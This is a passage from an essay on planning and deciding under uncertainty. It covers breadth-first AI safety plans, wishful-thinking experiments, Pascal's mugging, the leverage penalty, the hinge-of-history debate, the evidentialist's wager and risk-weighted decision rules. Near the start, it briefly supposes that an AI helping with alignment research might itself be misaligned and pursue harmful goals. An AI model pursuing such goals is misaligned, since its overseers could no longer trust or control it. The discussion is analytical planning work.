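The number of assumptions behind a plan matters less if the plan can survive some of them being false. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* contrasts "depth-first" plans, in which each step depends on the one before, with "breadth-first" plans, which contain several actions that can work under different conditions. If a plan needs every one of n independent conditions, and condition i has probability p_i, its chance of success is

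$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

If any one of them is enough, the chance is

$$P(\text{any}) = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

If three independent conditions are each 30% likely, a plan that needs all of them works 2.7% of the time, and a plan that needs at least one works about 66% of the time.

The essay's main example is the safety plan Google published in April 2025, which it considers the best among the leading AI companies' plans it knows of. It lists eight conditions the plan depends on:

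- AI systems improve at a fairly predictable pace.
- When stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to develop protections.
- Google or someone else can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests can reveal dangerous abilities.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can easily spot misalignment, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
- Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research.
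- An AI capable enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity's survival.
- An AI that is strong but not superintelligent can solve alignment.

As the table of assumptions shows, eight independent conditions that are each 90% likely will all be true only 43% of the time. The condition about the AI that helps with research is easier to meet than the others because any one of three alternatives would satisfy it. If each alternative has an independent 50% chance of being true, at least one will be true 87.5% of the time. The plan also has two lines of defence, one to stop a model from pursuing harmful goals and another to limit the damage if it does so anyway.

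These figures are too high if a single event would make all the alternatives fail. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI abilities suddenly jump, and that a jump would make all three fail. Each can still have a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 87.5% to about 60%. A good backup plan should therefore work in the circumstances that would make the main plan fail.

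Pursuing several plans can also spread people and money too thinly. If a group could give one plan a 30% chance of success, splitting its resources among three independent plans is worthwhile only if each still has a chance above about 11%. According to the essay, the first few alternatives matter most, and it doesn't recommend adding more endlessly. Writing the alternatives down shows which routes to success need the fewest conditions and where the largest gaps are.

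Under a breadth-first plan, the lifeboat's crew might stay near the wreck with the flares ready and raise the sail only if the wind turns. They could then take advantage of a ship or a west wind without assuming that either will come.

### How a needed assumption comes to seem likely

It is a psychological question whether people can act on an assumption for long without coming to believe it. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Arnold, 2024) describes an exercise in which people seemed to start believing their assumptions within minutes. Arnold asked three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, to solve a level of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules by moving words around. Players normally learn by experimenting, but he asked the researchers to write out a complete plan, give a probability for each step, and try to get it right the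 first time.

Each of them studied the level and decided that it looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They then put the chance that the assumption was true at about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another assumption that they would not normally have thought likely, and again said about 70%. Each made three attempts, and all nine failed. Only one researcher lowered his estimate, to 60%.

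If those estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about one in 38,000. The attempts were probably not independent, since each person made three at the same level. But if the estimates had been accurate, the chance of all three people failing on their first attempt would still have been only 2.7%.

The researchers' reasoning had some basis. The game's designer had made sure that every level had a solution, so if a level could be solved only if an assumption was true, the assumption had to be true. But the researchers mistook the only solution they could think of for the only one that existed. The inference is even weaker outside a game, where a problem may have no solution.

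Three people are a tiny sample, and Arnold had no control group whose plans didn't depend on a doubtful assumption. Puzzles are also more deliberately counterintuitive than most research problems, though they give clearer feedback. His girlfriend ran a similar exercise with other young people and got similar results.

A later group, which included more experienced AI safety workers and several pessimists, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third gave each of three attempts about even odds and was surprised every time by what went wrong. The group may have done better because its members were more experienced or more pessimistic, or because they happened to be better at puzzles.

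### Experiments on wishful thinking

People's hopes and forecasts tend to agree. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* found a correlation of 0.43 between how desirable experts thought future scenarios were and how probable they thought them. Neither result shows that hope causes the forecast. In an election, for example, good news about a candidate may increase both, and some people may support whoever they expect to win. Controlled experiments can test whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely.

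*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviewed only experiments that varied what people had reason to want. In a typical experiment, people learned how many cards in a pack were marked and could win or lose something if they drew a marked one. When experimenters asked for a yes-or-no prediction, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high if people wanted it, across 12 samples totaling 841 people. If half would otherwise have predicted the outcome, wanting it would raise the share to 69%.

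When experimenters asked how likely an outcome was, people's desire for it changed their answers by only 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples and 286 people. Five samples from more natural settings, with 409 people, showed a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations.

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues assigned each of 269 students one of the two teams in a video of a real basketball game and promised them a candy bar if their team won. They stopped the video with ten seconds left and one team ahead by a point. When asked which team would win, 75.4% of the students chose their own, but only 48.9% did when asked which team was more likely to win. These results combine an original study with a direct replication. A preregistered study of an endurance race also found more bias in predictions. Park and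 colleagues suggest that people feel freer to follow a hunch when asked for a prediction.

Arnold's researchers gave percentages and were still far too optimistic, perhaps because they couldn't think of other solutions and not because they wanted the assumption to be true. His exercise also involved a plan whose success depended on the belief, while the cards and basketball games did not.

Fear may affect judgement more than the hope of a reward does. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people were asked to identify patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. There was no such effect when the patterns meant a gain. Someone judging the chance of a catastrophe also faces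 a frightening outcome and ambiguous evidence, though recognising a pattern on a screen is a very different task.

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) attributed both optimism and pessimism in probability judgements to people misreading their own arousal. De Molière and Harris failed to replicate the results in 2016, and their combined analysis supported the view that there was no effect.

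Knowing about the bias may not protect people much from it. On the day before the 2020 US presidential election, Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026), in *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, offered people a dollar for correctly predicting the winner. Among the 329 who preferred one of the candidates, 86% of Biden's supporters and 82% of Trump's predicted that their own candidate would win. Their probability estimates also followed their preferences. Some were asked to predict how a supporter of the other candidate would answer, and most said the supporter would expect that candidate to win. Imagining the other side's point of view did not weaken the link between preference and expectation, although it had done so in an earlier study of the 2016 election.

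### Keeping the wager apart from the credence

The practical remedy is to write down an assumption's probability separately from the reasons for acting on it. The lifeboat's crew could record a 10% chance that the current is flowing east, a 50% chance of reaching land if it is, and a 3% chance that a ship will find them if they stay. Anyone who wanted to change the 10% would then need evidence about the current. The other figures already account for the risk that everyone will die if the current isn't flowing east. The only exception is when confidence itself helps bring about the result, as with the passengers who might resist the train robbers.

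Park and colleagues' results suggest that it may also help to ask which outcome is more likely instead of what will happen. Another option that may help is to get an estimate from someone whose own plan doesn't depend on the answer.

The record should list every assumption, including those the planner made months ago and no longer notices. Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if these were wrong. Before adding another assumption, the planner should estimate the chance that the whole list is true, because the earlier assumptions lower that chance too. The planner should then compare the plan again with the best plan that doesn't rely on the list.

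A written plan can also specify in advance what would end the wager. In the 2017 dialogue, Amber says her company can't plan for security until it knows what it will be protecting, because any plan would turn out to be wrong. Coral replies that nearly all business plans turn out to be wrong but are still useful, because writing one down shows whether success is possible, which beliefs to test first and which results should cause alarm.

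Rowing the lifeboat has a better chance than waiting only if the probability of a helpful current is above 6%, since half of 6% is 3%. Before leaving the wreck, the crew could watch which way some floating wood drifts. Suppose the wood appears to move east 80% of the time if the current is flowing east, and 10% of the time if it is not. If the wood appears to move east, the chance of a helpful current rises from 10% to 47%, and the crew should row. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 2.4%, and they should stay where they are.

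## Opposed wagers, small probabilities and claims of unusual influence

The lifeboat's crew could sensibly row on a 10% chance of a helpful current, and 7% would also have been enough. Some wagers rest on hypotheses that are millions or trillions of times less likely, and their supporters argue that the stakes are large enough to make up for it. If that argument always worked, anyone could control another person's choices by describing a big enough prize.

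### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Although the stranger is almost certainly lying, the expected number of deaths falls below one only if the chance that he is telling the truth is less than one in 3^^^^3.

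It is hard to justify a probability that low. A common rule for setting prior probabilities, those assigned before seeing any evidence, is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit (binary digit) in its shortest full description. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's 2013 sequel, considers a stranger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A 332-bit description would make the prior low enough to offset that number, and a story about beings who run our universe on a computer might well need that many bits. But the promised effect can grow far faster than the description. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, and nobody could claim that a story promising to save that many lives takes a googol bits to describe.

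Yudkowsky regrets that many people now call any appeal to high stakes a Pascal's mugging. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and high stakes don't make a probability low. The probability that matters is the chance that one's own action makes the difference. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* imagines a mugger who says there is a 50% chance that everyone will go to hell. Even if he were right, handing over a wallet would almost certainly not prevent it. Similarly, someone who defends work on AI risk has to show that the work has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk, not just that the risk is high.

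### When opposed wagers cancel

The traditional reply to Pascal is the many-gods objection. For every god who rewards belief, there might be another who rewards disbelief, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. If both rewards are infinite, belief and disbelief each have some chance of an infinite gain, so comparing their expected values gives no reason to prefer either.

This reply works less well when the stakes are finite. If paying the stranger has a probability p of saving N lives and a probability q of causing N deaths, the expected gain is (p − q)N lives. Suppose p is one in a trillion, q is nine-tenths of p, and N is 10¹⁸. The possible deaths offset nine-tenths of the expected benefit, but paying still saves an expected 100,000 lives.

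A tiny chance of great harm and a tiny chance of great benefit cancel when nothing favours one over the other. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause vast suffering in some world that contains ours. It might equally well prevent such suffering, so the possibility gives no reason to avoid typing it. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub wants a free pint and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the whole future of humanity. The same answer applies unless he can give some reason why the pint would make the future better rather than worse.

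Yudkowsky's mugger does give a reason to pay, though a very weak one. People carry out their threats and promises somewhat more often than they do the reverse, so his words make paying slightly more likely to help than to harm. Yudkowsky argues that nothing would make these two probabilities exactly equal, and with stakes this large, even a tiny difference would determine the choice.

Most of the opposed wagers about the long-run future don't cancel either, because they are reasons for different projects. Methods that help commanders back down are useful if there is conflict, and welfare standards are useful if there is cooperation. A donor can fund whichever has the larger expected effect, or both. Effects cancel only where the same action helps in one future and does harm in another, as with the stronger international agency that a victor might use to control everyone else. Its expected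 benefit was 0.003 and its expected harm was 0.002. The difference of 0.001 is a reason to act, but small changes in the credences could reverse it, so it would be sensible to find out more first.

### The leverage penalty

In a comment on the 2007 essay, Robin Hanson proposed answering the mugger by assuming that great harm to many people has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to bring about, rather than by assuming that such harm is unlikely. Yudkowsky understood the reasoning after another commenter restated it. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so hardly any of them can be in the position the mugger describes.

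The reasoning becomes exact if we count. Suppose there are M people, and the fate of each depends on the choices of at most m people. There are then at most mM pairs made up of one person and someone who controls that person's fate. Anyone who controls the fates of N people accounts for N of these pairs, so at most mM/N people can have that much control. Someone who knows only that they are one of the M people should therefore put the chance that they have it at

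$$P \le \frac{m}{N}$$

If m is 1, the prior is at most 1/N, so the expected number of people affected is at most N × 1/N = 1, however large N is. This reduction in the prior is called the leverage penalty.

Evidence can overcome the penalty by raising the odds of a claim. An observation that is 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies those odds by 1,000. The table starts from a prior of 1/N and shows the expected number of people affected.

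| Strength of evidence | Claim to affect 1 million | Claim to affect 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million to 1 | 500,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 billion to 1 | 999,000 | about 1 billion |

While a claim remains improbable, its expected effect roughly equals the strength of the evidence for it. The number of people involved matters only once the evidence makes the claim fairly likely.

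Very strong evidence is more common than it sounds. Any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses has a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, but someone who watches and records the tosses has good reason to believe the result. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky uses roughly one in 10⁶⁸ as the prior probability of being among the 100 billion humans born so far, if those humans will decide the fate of some 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. Almost nobody else in such a universe would have the experience of looking around a room on Earth, so that experience can provide the 226 bits of evidence needed to overcome the prior. He concludes that the penalty doesn't count against ordinary work on existential risk. But if later civilisations run many simulations of the early Earth, the experience is less distinctive and one's expected influence is smaller.

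The penalty has strange results when the numbers are larger. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. No human brain could take in enough evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, so a person who applies the penalty must keep disbelieving the mugger's promise to save a googolplex lives. A physicist who applied it would also have to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory if the theory implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

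The arithmetic in the table softens this. If the torn sky is a billion times as likely when the mugger is honest, the person should value the payment at a billion lives and hand over the five dollars, while still almost certain that the promise is false. Yudkowsky finds that state of mind suspicious. He would rather conclude that his prior was wrong, although he admits that this isn't strictly consistent with probability theory.

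Commenters also objected that the mugger could threaten an enormous number of pigs, or one giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3^^^^3 people. The argument for the penalty assumed that one might have been any of those affected. If pigs could never be in a position to make such a choice, their number is no reason to doubt that one is in that position. One can apply the penalty to every kind of effect, but that requires a different justification.

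The penalty must also be combined with the earlier rule about complexity. With a prior of exactly 1/N, every offer to save N lives is worth one expected life. There are infinitely many such offers, one for each value of N, so their total expected value is infinite. Yudkowsky thinks combining the two penalties is the best candidate available, though he calls the problem wide open.

### Whether the present is unusually influential

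The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, for example the top million. He measures influence by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. According to his 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, people in the effective altruism community who accept longtermism generally give the hinge hypothesis a credence of more than 10%.

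MacAskill's main argument, which resembles the leverage penalty, is that before considering any evidence, people should think themselves equally likely to occupy any place in a ranking of everyone by influence. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion will live, it is one in 100 million. Raising even that chance to one in ten would take evidence more than ten million times as likely if the person is in the top million as if they are not. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance raises the odds of its hypothesis only about threefold.

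He also thinks the hypothesis is "fishy". If a supposedly shuffled pack comes out in perfect order, the likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it, even though any other order would be just as improbable from a shuffled pack. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect their reasoning. Present events are vivid, and those who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to exaggerate that risk. If one in 1,000 groups living at ordinary times would make this mistake, the mere fact that a group has reached the conclusion makes it at most 1,000 times as likely to be true. That raises a probability of one in 100 million to only about one in 100,000.

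A second argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that later generations may know better how to use money. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of almost no existential risks, and could have done nothing about the others. That person would have done better to pass money on to us. MacAskill expects knowledge to keep growing, so our successors may have the same advantage over us. Money also grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years at a real return of 5%. He concludes that people who want to do the most good should generally invest now and spend later.

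Toby Ord replied to the 2019 post by proposing a prior that gives early people a better chance of being the most influential. He used a Jeffreys prior, but a simpler one illustrates the idea. If a trillion trillion people ever live, we can number them in order of birth and spread our credence about who is most influential evenly over the orders of magnitude of those numbers. The ten billion people born after the first hundred billion then have about a 0.17% chance of including the most influential person. If every person were equally likely, their chance would be one in a hundred trillion.

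MacAskill objects that a prior like Ord's would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. The illustration has the same problem, since it gives a 46% chance that the most influential person was among the first hundred billion people. He adds that the results depend heavily on which group one counts, and that nobody would use such a prior to guess who will be the funniest person ever. He thinks that if being early makes people influential, the reasons should be treated as evidence and not be built into the prior.

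MacAskill accepts that there are reasons to think the present is unusually influential. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given sum is a larger share of total resources than it would be if we had settled others, and messages can reach almost anyone immediately. The economy is also growing faster than it can continue to grow. At 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's economic output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on important inventions, periods of rapid growth may be especially influential, because that is when people are most likely to make them. MacAskill says that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the current 10,000 years or so. Spread evenly, that 10% would be 0.1% for each century. This estimate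 is about the most influential century, not about who is among the million most influential people, but it shows how far a few plain facts can move an estimate from its starting point.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds neither of MacAskill's arguments convincing. He objects that the definition of influence is ambiguous and that the argument from priors depends on a nontraditional version of the hypothesis. Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries as a whole, and a period can be decisive even if few individuals in it have much influence. MacAskill chose his version because someone deciding whether to spend or invest needs to compare the present with later times, including times later in those same centuries.

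In deciding whether to spend now or invest, though, the trillions of people in the distant future matter only if money can reach them. Someone who could invest for 200 years at 5% should spend now if a dollar does more than 17,000 times as much good today as it would then. If influence depends on one's share of the world economy, and investments grow one percentage point faster than the economy, the threshold is only about seven times. A sevenfold advantage is much easier to believe than being among the million most influential people of all time. MacAskill himself estimated in 2025 that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future. That also suggests the century is important, although it doesn't show how much any donor could change.

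### The Evidentialist's Wager

The leverage penalty assumes that only a few people can control any one person's fate. That limit may not apply if people can treat their own choices as evidence of what others will choose. Under evidential decision theory, they should do so, while under causal decision theory only an act's effects count. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually follow the evidential one, even if the causal one seems much more likely to be correct.

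Their main example involves two boxes of medicine. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw that the person would take only box B, and is empty otherwise. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both. On evidential decision theory, taking only box B has an expected value of 9.9 lives (0.99 × 10) and taking both has an expected value of 1.1 lives (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11), so taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives.

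Suppose the person has 1% credence in evidential decision theory and 99% in causal decision theory, and weights the gain under each theory by their credence in it. The weighted gain is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 from taking one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 from taking both, so the person should take both. The evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large to change this.

The universe probably contains, or will contain, many people who reason in similar ways and face similar choices. Taking one box is evidence that they will do so too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. If each of them is 1% more likely to take one box given that the altruist does, 1,025 such people make the evidential stakes 11.25 times as large. The causal stakes don't change, since the altruist doesn't affect what the others choose. With more people than that, the evidential theory determines the choice despite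 its credence of 1%.

The argument assumes that evidential decision theory deserves some credence, that enough similar agents exist, that the person is an altruist, and that people should hedge between decision theories. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues change the contents of the boxes. If the transparent box holds only a stick of gum and the other may hold a million doses, most people feel they should leave the gum, even if they favour causal decision theory. They also imagine a $5 book from the far future that proves which theory is right. Refusing to buy it would seem reckless with lives at stake, but on either theory alone it is better to save the $5 and act at once.

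Hedging between decision theories leads to a regress, because someone who is unsure which theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty. One candidate rule is to follow the theory one finds most probable, but this ignores the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that someone will find a solution.

Hedging also requires a common scale, since stakes can be higher on one theory than on another only if they can be compared. Comparison is very difficult for moral theories, which may differ on what is valuable. It is easier here because on both theories people should maximise expected value. The theories differ only in the probabilities they use, so a life saved can count the same in both calculations.

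MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which this choice of scale works against the evidential theory, in reply to the suspicion that it favours that theory from the start. A person can take a sure $10,000 for charity along with a second box that may hold $20,000, or take only the second box. The person's evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and gives the proceeds to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Adding the twin leaves the causal stakes at $10,000 but cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

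Some agents may be "evil twins", who tend to do the opposite of whatever one does, and this raises the many-gods problem again. If they exactly balanced the agents who choose alike, the extra evidential stakes would disappear, but MacAskill and colleagues think such a balance would be a striking coincidence. If evil twins were more numerous, evidential decision theory would itself recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher on that theory. Evidential decision theory would therefore probably still decide the matter, but a person who knows little about distant agents would be unsure which act it favours.

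The wager becomes much stronger in an infinite universe. On one leading way of comparing infinite worlds, the evidential stakes keep growing as we consider larger regions of space, while the causal stakes stay the same. Any credence above zero in evidential decision theory is then enough for the wager to succeed. Someone might resist this conclusion by doubting the method of comparison, which conflicts with other plausible principles, or by doubting that a nearly negligible credence should ever have so much influence on a choice.

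### The dispute over fanaticism

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit.

The argument for accepting fanaticism proceeds by small steps. The first project is certain to save a million lives. A second would save ten times as many and is 1% less likely to work, which seems clearly better. A third changes the second in the same way. After 2,000 such steps, the project has about a one in 540 million chance of saving 10²⁰⁰⁶ lives. If each project is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Anyone who disagrees must say either that at some step no increase in the number of lives saved could make up for a slightly lower chance of success, or that a series of improvements can end in something worse.

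A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* gave another reason to rely on expected value even for a one-off choice. Someone who knew they would become a randomly chosen person, and wanted only to avoid being murdered, would do best to minimise the expected number of murders. The argument works only when there are two possible outcomes, one good and one bad.

People who discount very small probabilities can reply that expected value is most convincing when people gamble often. Someone who takes thousands of one-in-a-hundred gambles will probably get close to the average result. Nobody can take enough one-in-a-trillion-trillion gambles for that to happen, so a person who accepts every such gamble will almost certainly lose them all.

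The simplest form of discounting treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Suppose the threshold is one in ten million, and 20 million people can each make a small donation to prevent a disaster. Only one person's donation would prevent it, and nobody knows whose. Each person ignores their one-in-20-million chance of making the difference, so nobody donates and the disaster is certain. The threshold also gives full weight to a probability just above it and none to one just below.

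Another option is to start out extremely confident that muggers are lying or mistaken. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers this the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, because of the difficulties that the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas have found in the alternatives. It concedes that such priors would still allow some long-shot gambles, and that evidence may override them. Priors strong enough to resist all evidence would again leave a person believing the mugger's promise is false even after seeing the sky torn open.

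Accepting fanaticism has a cost that is less obvious than losing five dollars. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, discusses a gamble called the Pasadena game. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with gains and losses that grow as they become less likely. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

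Reordering the terms can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Any gamble that includes a chance of playing it, however small, also has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the long-run future supports a distribution with the same defect. If so, standard expected value theory doesn't imply that any action is better than another, which would undermine the calculation that led people to fanaticism. He proposes an extension of the theory that restores the comparisons, and notes that some forms of risk aversion might also do so. Fanatics therefore need more than standard expected value theory to justify their choices.

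All of these positions have serious drawbacks, but most decisions about the long run don't require a choice between them. The wager on a lasting fall in existential risk could succeed with a credence of a few percent in that hypothesis. At that credence, both a fanatic and someone who ignores chances below one in ten million would give the hypothesis its full weight, provided the action's own chance of making the difference is also above the threshold. A single donor's chance may well be below it.

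### How far to adjust

Baumann, who favours moderate shifts in priorities, thinks people should take wagers more seriously if they believe most future suffering will come from very unlikely worst cases. He also points out that the leverage penalty applies only to priors, so a hypothesis with a lot of evidence can still support a strong wager.

The penalty's arithmetic shows why the adjustment should often be moderate. Suppose an argument implies that one project does 1,000 times as much good as an ordinary one, and we give this a prior of one in 1,000. If the argument is three times as likely to look convincing when its conclusion is true, the probability rises to about 0.3%. If the project does as much good as an ordinary one when the conclusion is false, its expected value is about four times the ordinary amount. That is a good reason to move some money, but a modest difference in cost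 or in the chance of doing harm could outweigh it. A rival wager with the same prior and payoff, but evidence that favours it by a factor of two instead of three, would be worth about three times the ordinary amount, so neither would overwhelm the other.

With evidence of 1,000 to 1, the same project would be worth about 500 times the ordinary amount, and a moderate response would be a mistake. But most wagers about the long-run future rest on informal arguments, which rarely provide evidence that strong. The bias Baumann warns about could also easily lead someone who has spent years on one wager to mistake evidence of 3 to 1 for evidence of 30 to 1, and so to value the project at about 30 times the ordinary amount instead of four.

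## Decision rules that weigh good and bad futures differently

People who agree on every credence and stake can still choose different wagers if they disagree about how much a possible disaster should count against a possible success. Expected value gives a loss the same weight as a gain of the same size and probability. Other rules give bad outcomes extra weight, or don't require a single credence for each outcome.

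To compare the rules, suppose a donor can fund one of three projects. By the donor's values, humanity's survival would be good in the favourable future and bad in the unfavourable one, which contains more suffering than happiness. The numbers are invented and measure how much good each project does compared with doing nothing.

| | Favourable future | Unfavourable future |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 100 | −60 |
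| Improving institutions | 40 | 10 |
| Immediate aid | 5 | 5 |

At a 60% credence in the favourable future, the expected value of preventing extinction is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36. Improving institutions is worth 28 and immediate aid 5, so the donor should prevent extinction. Below a credence of about 54%, improving institutions would be better.

The case for maximizing expected value is strongest when people gamble often, but humanity has only one long-run future. If it turns out badly, no later success will make up for the loss. Maximizing expected value can also lead to fanaticism when the stakes are large enough, meaning that a tiny chance of an extreme outcome determines the choice.

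### Best cases, worst cases and regrets

Under the maximin rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −60, 10 and 5, so a donor following the rule should improve institutions, the option with a worst outcome of 10. The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody can estimate them and the worst outcome would be unbearable.

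Maximin's weakness is that it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. If preventing extinction gained a million units in the favourable future and 9 in the unfavourable one, maximin would still favour institutions because their worst outcome is one unit better, even if the donor were 99.9% sure that the future would be favourable. Maximin also gives no guidance when every option could end in the same catastrophe.

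The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that counts the best case too. The chooser picks a degree of optimism, α, between 0 and 1, and scores each option as

$$\alpha \times \text{best outcome} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst outcome}$$

Preventing extinction scores 160α − 60 and institutions score 30α + 10, so the donor should switch to preventing extinction when α rises above about 0.54. Expected value gives the same threshold because both projects do better in the favourable future. Unlike a credence, which should reflect the evidence, α describes the chooser's temperament.

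Hurwicz's rule and expected value give different scores to a project that does its good when things go badly. Suppose a refuge for persecuted people is worth 50 in the unfavourable future and nothing in the favourable one. With α at 0.6, Hurwicz's rule scores the refuge at 30, ahead of institutions at 28, because the optimism weight applies to the refuge's best outcome, which occurs in the unfavourable future. With a 60% credence in the favourable future, the refuge's expected value is only 20.

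Hurwicz's rule also ignores how likely the best and worst cases are. Suppose one project gains 100 in 99 of 100 equally likely futures and loses 60 in the other, while a second project gains 100 in only one of those futures and loses 60 in the other 99. The rule gives both projects the same score.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule called minimax regret. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome the chooser could have achieved in that future. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

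| | Regret in favourable future | Regret in unfavourable future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Improving institutions | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Immediate aid | 95 | 5 | 95 |

Institutions win again. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed opportunity as a kind of loss, so aid does badly despite being safe.

The main objection is that adding an option the rule excludes can change the choice between the others, and it is hard to see why an excluded option should matter. Suppose a reckless project would gain 130 in the favourable future and lose 200 in the unfavourable one. Its largest regret is 210, so the rule excludes it. But it raises the best possible result in the favourable future to 130, which increases the largest regret for institutions to 90. Preventing extinction still has a largest regret of 70, so under the rule the donor should now choose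 that instead.

### Jonas on staking humanity's existence

The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when new technology could have catastrophic effects, bad prognoses should take priority over good ones. He reasoned that natural change happens in many small steps, so most errors are small, while modern technology brings change in a few enormous steps that may be impossible to reverse. He also argued that nobody can predict the distant effects of these steps well enough to weigh the good against the bad.

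Jonas also argued that people may gamble with what belongs to them, and that in an emergency a statesman may risk a nation's future to avert something worse. But he held that nobody may stake humanity's existence, or its existence in a form worth calling human, for the sake of improvement, because people can live without the improvement and those who would never exist can't agree to the bet. He also thought humanity has a duty to exist, which comes before any benefit to its members.

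Jonas concluded that people should treat a possible catastrophe of this kind as if it were certain when deciding what to do. This means betting on the bad outcome, and he compared it to Pascal's wager. If a technology had a 99.9% chance of making everyone rich and a 0.1% chance of ending humanity, he would forbid it however great the riches.

The usual reply to Jonas is that inaction is also a gamble. A society that stops all risky research may have no defence against an asteroid or an engineered disease. Suppose going ahead carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and stopping carries a 0.2% risk. If Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence applies to both courses, it permits neither. Letting people choose the smaller risk would require the probabilities that Jonas hoped to do without.

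Jonas could answer that creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one, and his exception for emergencies allows some risky rescues. His argument is therefore most persuasive against risking survival for wealth or convenience, and much less useful for choosing between two dangers.

A rule that puts the worst case first also doesn't specify which case is worst. Jonas feared above all that humanity would disappear or lose what makes it human. For the donor in the example, the worst result is a civilisation that survives in misery, so maximin counts against preventing extinction.

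### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Maximin gives all the weight to the worst case, but someone can be averse to risk without ignoring the other cases. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She must choose between a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has a higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

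The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. It uses a function R to convert probabilities into weights, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. The weight of an outcome is R of the chance of doing at least that well, minus R of the chance of doing better. When there are only two possible outcomes, the value of an option is

$$\text{worse outcome} + R(p) \times (\text{better outcome} - \text{worse outcome})$$

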